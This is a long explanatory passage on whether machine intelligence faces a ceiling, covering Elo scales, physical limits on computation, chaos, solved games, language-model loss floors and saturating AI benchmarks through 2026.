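Chess ratings show both effects. Ord explains that the Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, in which a player twice as strong as another has two-to-one odds of beating them. Every 400 points of lead multiplies the odds by ten. The expected score in the table is the average number of points per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as half.

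| Elo lead | Ratio of strengths | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 400 | 10 | 0.91 |
| 800 | 100 | 0.99 |
| 1,200 | 1,000 | 0.999 |

If a player gains 400 Elo points a year, their rating rises steadily, their strength grows exponentially, and their expected score against a fixed opponent levels off. All three descriptions are correct, so the shape of a curve alone doesn't show whether progress is slowing.

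A scale without a maximum doesn't guarantee that there is always room to improve. In chess, the rules of the game can limit a player's lead even though the Elo formula doesn't. Suppose an opponent can draw one game in fifty against even a perfect player and loses the rest. The best possible average score against that opponent is 0.99, so nobody could earn a lead of more than about 800 Elo points by playing them.

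Which scale is more useful depends on the consequences of success or failure. If the owner's only loss is the cost of the glasses the robot breaks, the percentage is a good guide. Over a thousand glasses, going from 99 to 99.9 per cent saves nine, and going to 99.99 per cent saves about one more. The time between failures is the better guide if the robot has to complete a thousand steps in a row and any mistake ruins the job. With 99 per cent reliability per step, it would finish about one job in 23,000. With 99.9 per cent it would finish 37 per cent of jobs, and with 99.99 per cent, 90 per cent.

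Competition can also magnify small differences. Hutter suggests that in a society of agents close to AIXI's level, a tiny advantage on the Legg-Hutter scale might decide which survived or gained power, much as a split second decides a race, though he admits that the analogy is weak. If he is right, agents with almost identical scores could have very different effects on the world, even though none could score above the maximum.

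## What physics allows a thinking machine

AIXI gets the top score on the Legg-Hutter measure only because the theory gives it unlimited computation. A real machine has limited energy, space and time, and physics restricts how much it can compute with them. Physics also restricts what a machine can find out about the world, however much it computes.

### The cost of erasing a bit

In 1961, Rolf Landauer argued that a computer must give off heat whenever it erases information. Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that the laws of motion never turn two different states of a closed system into the same state, so an erased bit must leave a trace somewhere. If the trace is elsewhere in the memory, the computer has only moved the bit. Otherwise the trace is in the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

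Erasing one bit releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature above absolute zero. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. At that minimum, one joule, roughly the energy needed to lift an apple one metre, could erase about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits.

Many basic operations erase information as a side effect. AND takes two bits and returns 1 only if both are 1. If it returns 0, the inputs could have been 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 0, and the output doesn't show which. NOT swaps 0 and 1, so doing it again recovers the input. Landauer's limit therefore applies to AND but not to NOT.

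### How fast matter can compute

Hans-Joachim Bremermann derived a limit on computing speed from the energy contained in matter and the uncertainty principle of quantum mechanics. His limit is about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second for each kilogram of computer. According to Lloyd, critics objected that Bremermann had misinterpreted the uncertainty principle.

Lloyd relies instead on a theorem by Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin. A switch computes by changing from one state to another that is clearly distinguishable from it. Margolus and Levitin proved that such a change takes any system at least *h*/4*E* seconds, where *h* is Planck's constant and *E* is the system's average energy above its lowest possible energy. If a one-kilogram computer could use all the energy in its mass, it could perform at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, four times Bremermann's figure. Dividing the energy among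 more switches wouldn't raise this limit, because each switch would be proportionally slower.

Nobody is likely to build this computer. Lloyd compares the state of its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. Correcting even one error per ten billion operations would produce 4 × 10²⁶ watts of heat, about as much as the Sun gives off. He estimates that a kilogram of ordinary matter, storing one bit on each atomic nucleus, could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations per second.

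The chip maker NVIDIA rates its current Rubin chip at 1.75 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Even if each of these counts as a thousand elementary operations, the limit for ordinary matter is still roughly 10²⁰ times higher. Engineers will have to deal with heat long before they reach that speed limit.

*Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) describes theoretical quantum systems with no upper limit on computing speed per unit of energy. Jordan argues that an upper bound on speed requires limits on how densely matter can store information and how fast signals can travel, as well as on energy.

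### Memory and distance

Jacob Bekenstein proposed a limit on density in 1981. In terms of bits, a sphere of radius *R* that contains energy *E* can hold at most

2π*RE* / (*ħc* ln 2),

where *c* is the speed of light and *ħ* is Planck's constant divided by 2π. For one kilogram of matter in a one-litre sphere, the formula gives about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits. Lloyd's more detailed estimate for a kilogram in a litre is only about 2 × 10³¹ bits, and storing one bit per nucleus would give about 10²⁵.

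Physicists still debate what Bekenstein's formula limits. It bounds entropy, and *Indeterministic finite-precision physics and intuitionistic mathematics* (2021) warns against treating entropy as information too readily. *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?* (2023) describes a widely accepted proof by Casini, but his version concerns how well a measurement can distinguish a region's contents from empty space. The dispute matters little for foreseeable machines, which will store far less than any version allows.

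The speed of light already limits how far a signal can travel in a computer between clock ticks. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) calculate in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* that light travels only 16 centimetres between ticks of NVIDIA's H100, an AI chip from 2022. At that clock rate, a signal would take at least 1,000 ticks to cross a computer 160 metres wide, and about 42 milliseconds, or nearly 80 million ticks, to cross one the size of the Earth.

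A bigger machine can therefore do more work at once, but its parts have to work for longer without exchanging information. This doesn't matter for a task that divides into independent pieces, such as trying a billion passwords. But spreading a calculation over a larger machine only makes it slower if every step needs the result of the step before.

Distance also limits self-models. An Earth-sized machine's central record of its far side would always be at least 42 milliseconds out of date, and the chips there could have changed state millions of times in that time. The machine could still keep a useful summary of facts that change more slowly, such as which regions were busy or broken.

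### How much more efficient chips could become

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which Forethought published as a rough research note, uses Landauer's limit to estimate how much more energy-efficient chips could become. Adding or multiplying two 8-bit numbers produces one 8-bit number, so each operation erases at least eight bits. The intermediate steps erase a few more, and Forethought rounds the total to ten. Landauer's limit allows about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule, or 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. The note estimates that today's chips perform about 10¹³ operations per joule, which leaves room for improvement by a factor of three million, or roughly 6.5 powers of ten.

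The figure for today's chips still holds. NVIDIA's specifications for a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubin chips imply about 7 × 10¹² operations per joule with 8-bit numbers and twice that with 4-bit numbers. These are the manufacturer's maximum rates, and real programs usually achieve less.

| Hardware or limit | Size of numbers | Operations per joule |
|---|---|---|
| H100 chip | 16 bits | 1.4 × 10¹² |
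| Rubin site | 16 bits | 1.6 × 10¹² |
| Rubin site | 8 bits | 7 × 10¹² |
| Rubin site | 4 bits | 1.4 × 10¹³ |
| Estimated limit of present chip technology | 16 bits | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ |
| Estimated limit of present chip technology | 4 bits | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ |
| Landauer's limit with ten erasures per operation | 8 bits | 3 × 10¹⁹ |

Ho and colleagues made the estimates for present technology by studying CMOS, the design used in almost all processors. Their central estimate is about 200 times the efficiency of the H100, though they consider values five times higher or lower quite plausible. Unlike Forethought's calculation, theirs includes the energy needed to charge the wires between transistors. In current chips, charging these wires probably takes more energy than switching the transistors.

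Forethought also assumes that erasing a bit always uses the minimum possible energy. A bit stored with so little energy would be unreliable, because the random motion of atoms could flip it. Ho and colleagues think reliable storage probably needs ten to a hundred times as much energy. With that correction, Forethought's 6.5 powers of ten fall to between 4.5 and 5.5.

Even this smaller gap is large compared with recent progress. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives the historical rate in its title. At that rate, chips would take about 16 years to improve 200-fold and about 44 years to improve three-million-fold. The 200-fold gain needs only better versions of existing technology, but the three-million-fold gain needs technology that nobody has yet developed.

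Landauer's limit restricts how much a machine can compute per joule, so a machine can also compute more by using more energy. Forethought estimates that AI chips could eventually use about 300,000 times as much power as they do now from sources on Earth, mainly by taking a larger share of a much larger supply of solar power. Capturing all the Sun's output would multiply that by another billion.

### Computing without erasing

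Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, and a computer can avoid doing that. One way is to build it from Toffoli gates, which have three inputs and three outputs. The first two bits pass through unchanged, and the third flips only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two. An ordinary AND gate loses its inputs, but the Toffoli gate keeps them, and applying it again restores all three bits.

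Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that reversible steps like this are enough for any computation. The computer stores intermediate results as it works, and erasing them would produce heat. To avoid this, it can copy the final answer and then run the computation backwards, which returns the rest of its memory to the starting state.

Landauer's principle sets no minimum energy for such a computation itself, but it does for correcting errors, because the computer has to erase the information that describes each error. Suppose a reversible machine makes one error in a billion operations and erases one bit to correct it. At 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule, it could perform up to 3 × 10²⁹ operations per joule, ten billion times Forethought's limit for conventional computing.

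Reversible computers are hard to build. Their circuits have to recover the energy they use to switch each transistor, whereas ordinary chips turn most of it into heat. Running computations backwards also takes extra time, and storing the intermediate results takes extra memory. According to Lloyd, engineers have built reversible circuits that waste considerably less energy than conventional ones. Ho and colleagues exclude reversible circuits from their estimate because using them would require a substantial redesign of existing chips.

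The redesign may become worthwhile fairly soon. Sandia National Laboratories' *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (2023) estimates that conventional chips are only about a factor of ten below their ultimate efficiency at the lowest level of the circuit. Ho and colleagues found much more room for improvement, although the two estimates don't measure quite the same thing.

### What more computation can't predict

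A machine with unlimited computing power would still be unable to forecast some things. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an article for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) point out that a task leaves little room to improve on human performance if people already do it almost perfectly, like tic-tac-toe, or if it is so hard that nothing can do it well. They place many forecasts in the second group because of chaos, the tendency of small errors in some systems to grow exponentially.

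Suppose errors in a temperature forecast double every day, so they grow by a factor of 1,024 every ten days. If the forecast starts with measurements accurate to a thousandth of a degree, it will be off by about one degree on day ten. To be equally accurate on day twenty, it would have to start with measurements accurate to about a millionth of a degree, and for day thirty, about a billionth.

Improving instruments and computers therefore extends the forecast by less and less for the same effort, and eventually can't extend it at all. The uncertainty principle guarantees some uncertainty at the scale of atoms. If an error in position as wide as an atom doubled every day, it would grow to a kilometre in about six weeks. This is only an illustration, because the real atmosphere doesn't have one constant doubling time. Heninger and Johnson report that after about ten days, actual weather simulations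 do worse than a guess based on the usual weather for the time of year.

In many chaotic systems, the averages stay predictable after the details become unpredictable. Nobody can know in March whether it will rain on a particular day in July, but a machine can still make the useful prediction that July will be warmer. A more intelligent machine might also find patterns that people have missed. However, Heninger and Johnson warn that in some systems the averages also change chaotically.

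They conclude that intelligence is much less useful where it can't improve predictions. That is true of forecasting contests, but in practice a machine can often do without the forecast, and intelligence can help it find plans that work whatever happens. A household robot that has to keep the laundry dry doesn't need to know three weeks ahead when it will rain. It can look out of the window every few minutes, or dry the laundry indoors.

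Chaos also prevents a machine from predicting its own distant future, for a different reason from the diagonal argument. If the robot hangs the laundry outside only on dry days, it can't know where it will be at noon three weeks from now, even with a perfect self-model, because it can't predict the weather that far ahead.

People may be partly unpredictable in the same way. Heninger and Johnson cite evidence that single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically. Whether this makes a whole person's behaviour unpredictable is an open question. If it does, even a superintelligent machine would find it harder to manipulate someone precisely over a long period.

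### Waiting for results

Some knowledge comes only from experiments, and experiments take time. To learn which corner of a garden is best for tomatoes, a robot has to wait for summer. It can plant all four corners at once, but a faster processor won't make the tomatoes ripen sooner. An accurate simulation would avoid the wait, but the robot might need years of experiments to find out whether the simulation was accurate.

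Suppose a research project consists of nine years of experiments and one year of thinking, with each experiment depending on the result of the last. A machine that thought infinitely fast would shorten the project from ten years to nine. To save more time, it would have to choose better experiments. If it could learn the same things from a third as many, the project would take three years. How much time intelligence can save depends on how many of the experiments are necessary, which is hard to know in advance.

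Genewein and colleagues include this delay in a table of fundamental limitations on superintelligent machines. The table begins with limits on energy, speed, memory and signals. It also covers limits on building physical things, since some logically possible arrangements of matter can't be made with finite space and energy, and the others take time and materials to make. Another entry is ignorance, because measurements are never perfectly precise and a machine can't observe or control everything. The remaining entries are computational complexity and undecidability.

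They add that these limits don't make it easy to predict whether such a machine could achieve a particular feat, such as "curing" ageing, simulating a full human brain or restoring the pre-industrial climate. The limits would settle the question only if someone knew what each feat required. A treatment for ageing might need a few cleverly chosen experiments or a century of trials, and Landauer's limit doesn't help determine which.

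### From computation to intelligence

Physics implies one kind of ceiling on the performance of a machine with fixed hardware. Only a finite number of programs fit in a finite memory, so on any given test there is a highest score that any of them can reach. This doesn't conflict with the proof that every computable agent can be improved on, because the better agent may need more memory. The argument doesn't show how high the ceiling is. Someone could find out by testing all 1,024 possible programs for a ten-bit memory, but nobody could test them all for a memory of 10²⁵ bits.

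To work out how intelligent a machine could become, we would also need to know how its performance depends on computation. The same physical limit on computation could allow very different gains in performance. Suppose chips became three million times as efficient and a machine kept the same power supply. If its performance were proportional to its computation, it would perform three million times as well. If each tenfold increase in computation added ten points to its score, it would gain 65 points. On tic-tac-toe, it would gain nothing.

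No single rule relates computation to intelligence for every machine, because two programs can use the same amount of computation with very different results. Genewein and colleagues note that giving a brute-force search more computing power fails on virtually all problems beyond toy examples, including chess. Most of the gains have come from searching more cleverly. A limit on operations therefore limits intelligence only if there is also a limit on how much intelligence a program can get from each operation.

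The theory we would need is a proof that a given level of performance takes at least a certain amount of computation, whatever the method. As a step towards this, Genewein and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Perrier that uses Landauer's principle to derive the minimum energy needed for algorithmic intelligence. The minimum computation for human-level performance can't be higher than what the brain uses, which *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) estimates at about 10¹⁶ calculations per second on about 10 watts, or 10¹⁵ per joule. Estimates of this kind are very uncertain, because nobody knows exactly what counts as a calculation in a brain. But if this one is roughly right, Forethought's limit allows about 30,000 times as many operations per joule as the brain performs, even without reversible computing. Human intelligence is therefore unlikely to be the most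 that physics permits for 10 watts, unless the brain already uses its calculations almost perfectly or extra calculations add very little.

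## Whether measured performance shows a ceiling

Physics and mathematics leave open how well a real machine could perform, but in checkers, machines have reached a proven ceiling. Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues proved in *Checkers Is Solved* (2007) that the game ends in a draw if neither player makes a mistake. Their program can get at least a draw against any opponent, so no player, however intelligent, can beat it.

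Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, too many to examine one by one. The researchers first worked backwards from the end of the game and computed the result of all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces. They then searched forwards from the start until they reached positions whose results they knew. To prove that a player can always draw, they had to consider every move the opponent might make, but only one good reply to each. The search therefore covered roughly 10¹⁴ positions, or one in five million.

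This ceiling applies to avoiding defeat. The proof doesn't always show how to win after an opponent's mistake, so another program might still beat weak players more often than one that follows the proof. The best human player may have been close to the ceiling long before the proof, since Marion Tinsley, a former world champion, lost only three games between 1950 and 1991.

### How close chess and Go programs are to perfect play

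Nobody has solved chess, but most experts think perfect play would end in a draw. If they are right, every game with a winner contains a mistake. In 2018, DeepMind reported that its program AlphaZero had played 1,000 games against Stockfish, a leading chess engine. AlphaZero won 155, lost six and drew 839, so at least 161 games contained a losing mistake. The number could be higher, because a player can make a losing mistake and still draw if the opponent misses the win.

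Draws are a sign of good play only in games where perfect play leads to a draw. In Connect Four, as *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* (2026) explains, the first player can always win by starting in the centre column, so two perfect players would never draw.

*A method for comparing chess openings* (2014) has an engine play against itself and uses Black's win rate as a measure of error, since White has the advantage of moving first. This rate can't be reliably zero, because an engine that looks a limited number of moves ahead will misjudge some positions. Even a rate of zero wouldn't prove that the engine was perfect, because two copies of an engine misjudge the same positions, and a mistake that neither can detect may never lead to a loss.

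Later improvements are better evidence that engines were still below the ceiling. Chess programs had been stronger than any human for over a decade when a new version of Stockfish came out in September 2020. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026) puts its gain over the previous version at about 130 Elo points, enough to score 68 per cent against it. In 36 of the 38 months from October 2020, the draw rate between human players in classical chess was higher than in any month before the pandemic. Players may have learned from the new engine to avoid mistakes that lose games, although the study had no data on who used it.

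More computation still makes chess programs stronger, but each increase helps less. The program in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) had an Elo rating of 1,658 when it chose moves without searching ahead and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. The last tenfold increase in searching added only 137 points. The level that extra searching can reach depends on the network as well as the game. A smaller network trained to copy the program reached only 2,873 with 100,000 searches per move, while the full program reached 3,114 with 10,000. The

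 shrinking gains therefore don't show that 3,251 is close to perfect play.

Go rarely ends in a draw, because the usual rules give White a half-point that prevents ties. But other evidence suggests that a Go program can be better than every human and still be far below the ceiling of perfect play. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, which plays at a superhuman level. Their program won more than 97 per cent of its games by luring KataGo into serious blunders, and skilled human players could learn the same method.

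### The floor in language-model loss

The equations that researchers use to predict language models' training results contain something that looks like a ceiling. During its initial training, or pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A lower loss is better, and a model that always gave the right token a probability of one in seven would have a loss of about 1.95.

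In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models and fitted the equation

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. The second and third terms shrink towards zero as the model and its training data grow. The constant *E* stays, so it is the floor that the loss approaches.

Their published values were *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, *α* = 0.34 and *β* = 0.28. Their best-known model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens. For a model of that size, the equation gives

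1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94.

Making the model and its training set larger could remove only about 0.25 of this loss. Making both ten times larger, which takes about a hundred times as much computation, would lower the loss by 0.12, to 1.81. Another hundredfold increase in computation would lower it by only 0.06.

The floor is uncertain. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original results from a published graph, refitted the same equation and got a floor of 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03. With their values, the predicted loss for Chinchilla is 1.97, only 0.16 above the floor. The original team confirmed that its fitting procedure had stopped too early.

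Both estimates depend on extending a curve far beyond the data, for one type of model and one collection of text. Researchers don't know how unpredictable language is, and their estimates of it vary greatly from text to text. *Excess entropy in natural language* (2011) argues that there may be no single correct set of probabilities for natural text. According to *Randomness, Information, and Complexity* (2012), estimates for written English keep falling slowly as the sample gets longer, and a limit of zero can't be ruled out.

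Even an exact floor on prediction error would not be a ceiling on intelligence. If a story says that somebody rolled a die, a reader with no other clues can't expect to guess the number more than one time in six. This limits how well the reader can predict the story, but not how well they can prove theorems or fold sheets.

Average loss also obscures progress on the tokens that require the most intelligence. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a hard problem. If a model raises the probability it gives the right answer from 1 per cent to 100 per cent, its loss on that token falls from 4.6 to zero, which lowers the average loss by less than 0.0005.

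Predicting what people write is also different from doing the same tasks as well as possible. A model that perfectly predicted a beginner's chess moves would predict blunders that a good player wouldn't make.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports a loss (also called log-perplexity) of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. The latest models are below 0.8. These figures come from a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, so they can't be compared with Chinchilla's 1.94.

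Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. At the end of 2025, anyone could have mistaken the slow decline for a plateau just above the floor. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the new figures as confirmation that pretraining can still improve. OpenAI attributes the faster fall mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

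Pachocki thinks loss is the best guide to progress. But according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric*, he acknowledges that the lowest achievable loss is unknown and that reasoning step by step makes a model more capable without lowering its loss. He also says that OpenAI's models began to settle open mathematical problems once the company moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76. That is only 0.15 below GPT-4's, so a small drop in loss can accompany a large gain in capability.

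### When the test runs out

A curve of test scores has to flatten as it nears 100 per cent, even if the systems taking the test keep improving. Tier 4 of FrontierMath is a set of research-level mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI. When it came out in July 2025, the best score by an AI system was about 5 per cent. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent, a figure that Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story* repeats. Even a much better model could score at most 2.4 points higher.

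The two scores come from different sets of problems. In June 2026, Epoch AI replaced the original 50 Tier 4 problems with a corrected set of 43, as part of an update that addressed errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. Faulty questions can create a false ceiling. If the answer key is wrong for ten problems out of fifty, a system that solves all fifty correctly will score only 80 per cent. Scores will then level off at 80 per cent, even though they appear to have room to rise. The corrections make the rise on Tier 4 harder to measure exactly, but they are very unlikely to explain most of it.

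The way a test is run can also create a false ceiling. ARC-AGI-3, the third version of Chollet's puzzles, is a set of two-dimensional games whose rules the player must work out. The best AI score in March 2026 was 0.50 per cent. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had been losing its earlier reasoning as it played. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level under the official conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels when OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and summarise long records.

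ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the newer model scored 62.7 per cent in September with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. This harness lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the same model scored 99.9 per cent with a different harness that used features from OpenAI. The standard score is better for comparing models, but the higher score shows that the model could do better than 62.7 per cent.

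### Measures that combine many tests

Researchers can avoid the ceiling of any single test by combining easy and hard ones. Epoch's Capabilities Index uses models that have taken several of the same tests to estimate how difficult each test is and how capable each model is. This lets researchers compare an old model with a new one even if the two never took the same test. The best score on the index has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024, with no plateau. GPT-5 had the best score in August 2025, at 150, and GPT-6 Astra had the best in September 2026, at 167.

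Progress appears to have sped up more recently, at least at Anthropic. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the company's internal data for eleven weeks and published its findings in November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

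METR also found no evidence of a major obstacle to progress over the next twelve months, though it has little confidence in that conclusion. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and might overstate real gains, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look high. Anthropic also removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

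Lewis (2026) objects in *General capability* that no such index can show whether progress is speeding up or slowing down. A degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature anywhere on the scale, but nobody knows whether a rise from 150 to 160 on an index is the same increase in capability as a rise from 160 to 170. He argues that the scores can at most rank models.

This is an equally good objection to claims about acceleration and to claims that AI is "hitting the wall". But the order alone shows that systems haven't reached a ceiling. If each new model can do things that the previous one couldn't, the previous one wasn't at the maximum, whatever the size of the step. The order is less clear when a model improves at some tasks and gets worse at others. In *AI #197*, for example, Mowshowitz found GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than earlier models but less useful in many respects.

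### Tasks that take people days

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. Its researchers measure length by timing human experts on a range of tasks, mostly in software. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The horizon became about 45 times longer between GPT-4 and GPT-5, while the trend in OpenAI's pretraining loss implies a fall of only about 0.05 over the same period.

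The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from about 5 to 66 hours. To find a model's limit, METR needs some tasks the model can do and some it can't. But most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and Claude Opus 4.6 could do some of the hardest, so the tasks gave little information about how much longer a task it could complete. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

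*We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that extending the range by having two people each attempt fifty new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work, which could easily cost more than a million dollars. The measurements may therefore stop because researchers run out of money for tests, even if the models continue to improve.

METR added longer tasks later in the year. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that capabilities relevant to AI research were still rising fast but becoming harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the best models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Cotra had predicted in January that the longest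 horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with only about a one in five chance that it would exceed 40 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

### What each gain costs

Steady progress can still involve diminishing returns if each step takes more resources than the last. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines the amount of computation with improvements in algorithms, grows about tenfold each year. They multiply a 1.5-fold improvement in hardware, a 2.5-fold increase in investment and a threefold improvement in algorithms, then round down. By this estimate, each gain of about 15 points on Epoch's index has taken ten times as much effective compute as the one before. On that trend, the next 30 points would take a hundred times as much as today.

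Whether this counts as diminishing returns depends partly on the scale, because the same progress could look exponential on another one. Although new gains cost more and more, the cost of reproducing old ones falls quickly. Genewein and colleagues expect the computing cost of running a fixed AI task to fall at least fourfold each year, so a task that costs a billion dollars today would cost about a quarter of a million in six years. Because new gains are expensive, progress could plateau if investment stopped growing. That plateau would come from limited resources, and cheaper computation could end it.

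OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents complete the company's own research tasks without human help, though success in research is harder to define than in most tests. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also varied with the kind of work. It was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs, 35 per cent for launching them and 25 per cent for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

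The median researcher's use of agents reached $2,400 a day in October at list prices, up 62 per cent from September. Researchers may be giving the agents more work, so total spending can't show whether each additional success is becoming more expensive. To show that, OpenAI would need to publish the cost per completed task, for tasks of the same difficulty, over several months.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam sees a growing gap between such figures and standard tests. He argues that tests favour tasks a computer can mark, while real work is much messier. From June to October, the length of OpenAI's research tasks that agents could complete 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly than forecasts based on METR's chart implied. This comparison is a good reason to doubt those forecasts, but it is weaker evidence of a ceiling, because success rates on OpenAI's tasks were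 still rising.

### Work that a computer can't mark

Tests differ enough from real work that performance on one could level off while performance on the other rises. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of ways in which its original tasks were unrealistic. A computer could score every task, none involved working with or against other agents, and few penalized mistakes or required careful use of a limited resource. A household robot could pass every such test and still be unable to agree with a family on what to cook.

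Developers also use automatic marking in training. They improve models at programming and mathematics through reinforcement learning because a computer can check millions of attempts. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in those two fields. It found no speed-up on another test, WeirdML V2, but there was too little earlier data to be sure.

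METR's November update included tasks that require judgement, and the models did much worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. At OpenAI, agents still have trouble with research judgement and planning experiments, according to TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

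People can already do these tasks, so a ceiling on intelligence itself couldn't explain the results. They may instead reflect a limit of current training methods. If models stopped improving at such work, it would still matter a great deal for the economy and for how quickly AI could improve itself, but a better way to train judgement could allow them to improve again.

### What a real ceiling would look like

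To find a ceiling on performance, researchers would need a test of sound, solvable problems that the best systems keep failing, even with more computation, data and time. Different designs from different developers would also have to stop improving at about the same level, since a plateau in one family of models could come from a weakness they share.

Evidence of a ceiling on general intelligence would require the same pattern on many unrelated tasks, including new ones. No current data show this. New models still score higher than old ones on Epoch's index, and the flattest curves come from tests on which models are already close to the maximum score.

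Scores can also level off because the people marking the answers can't tell good work from better work. Suppose a robot's owner rates its soup out of ten but can't taste the difference between a good soup and an excellent one. The ratings will stop rising once the soup is good, even if the robot keeps improving. Researchers could check for this by asking markers to compare pieces of work that the researchers know differ in quality. This becomes difficult when the best work is better than any marker could produce, though a marker may still recognise a correct proof or a bridge that stays up.

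Even a plateau that passed all these checks would be weaker evidence of a ceiling than a proof. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, their earlier program Chinook was much stronger than any human at checkers by 1996. Its results alone couldn't show whether a better player was possible, and the proof that perfect play leads to a draw came eleven years later. Chess has no such proof, and nobody has defined what perfect play would be for most of what people call intelligence.

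## Forecasters' arguments about where progress would stop

Since test scores don't show where machine intelligence would stop, forecasters reason from how machines might improve. Most start from the intelligence explosion that the mathematician I. J. Good predicted in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed everyone at all such activities could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Researchers now call this recursive self-improvement. Ord applies the term even when people still do almost all the work or the gains soon run out.

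### How far above people the limit might be

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) expected machines to surpass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years but doubted that their intelligence would then grow exponentially. He saw no reason to think people are close to the limit of intelligence, but also little reason to think the limit must be far above them. He gave Dunbar's number as an example of a limit that emerges from a complex system. Brain size correlates with social group size among primates, which suggests that people can maintain only 100 to 250 stable relationships.

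The example gives his argument little support, because the limit depends on brain size. A machine with more memory could presumably keep track of more people, so the limit would apply to systems with fixed resources, not to intelligence itself.

Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, accepts that physical and theoretical limits exist but thinks they may be too distant for machines to reach in practice. If so, an intelligence explosion would look the same to observers as it would without limits. Neither he nor Walsh estimates how far away the limits are, so they disagree mainly about what to assume while that is unknown.

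Genewein and colleagues consider it unlikely that AI would level off at or near human intelligence, at least if we count the intelligence of collectives. Engineers can copy an AI system along with everything it has learned, run as many copies as their computers allow, and let the copies share what each one learns. If the past decade's trends in hardware, investment and algorithms continued for another ten years, engineers could run more copies for each one they can run today than there are people on Earth.

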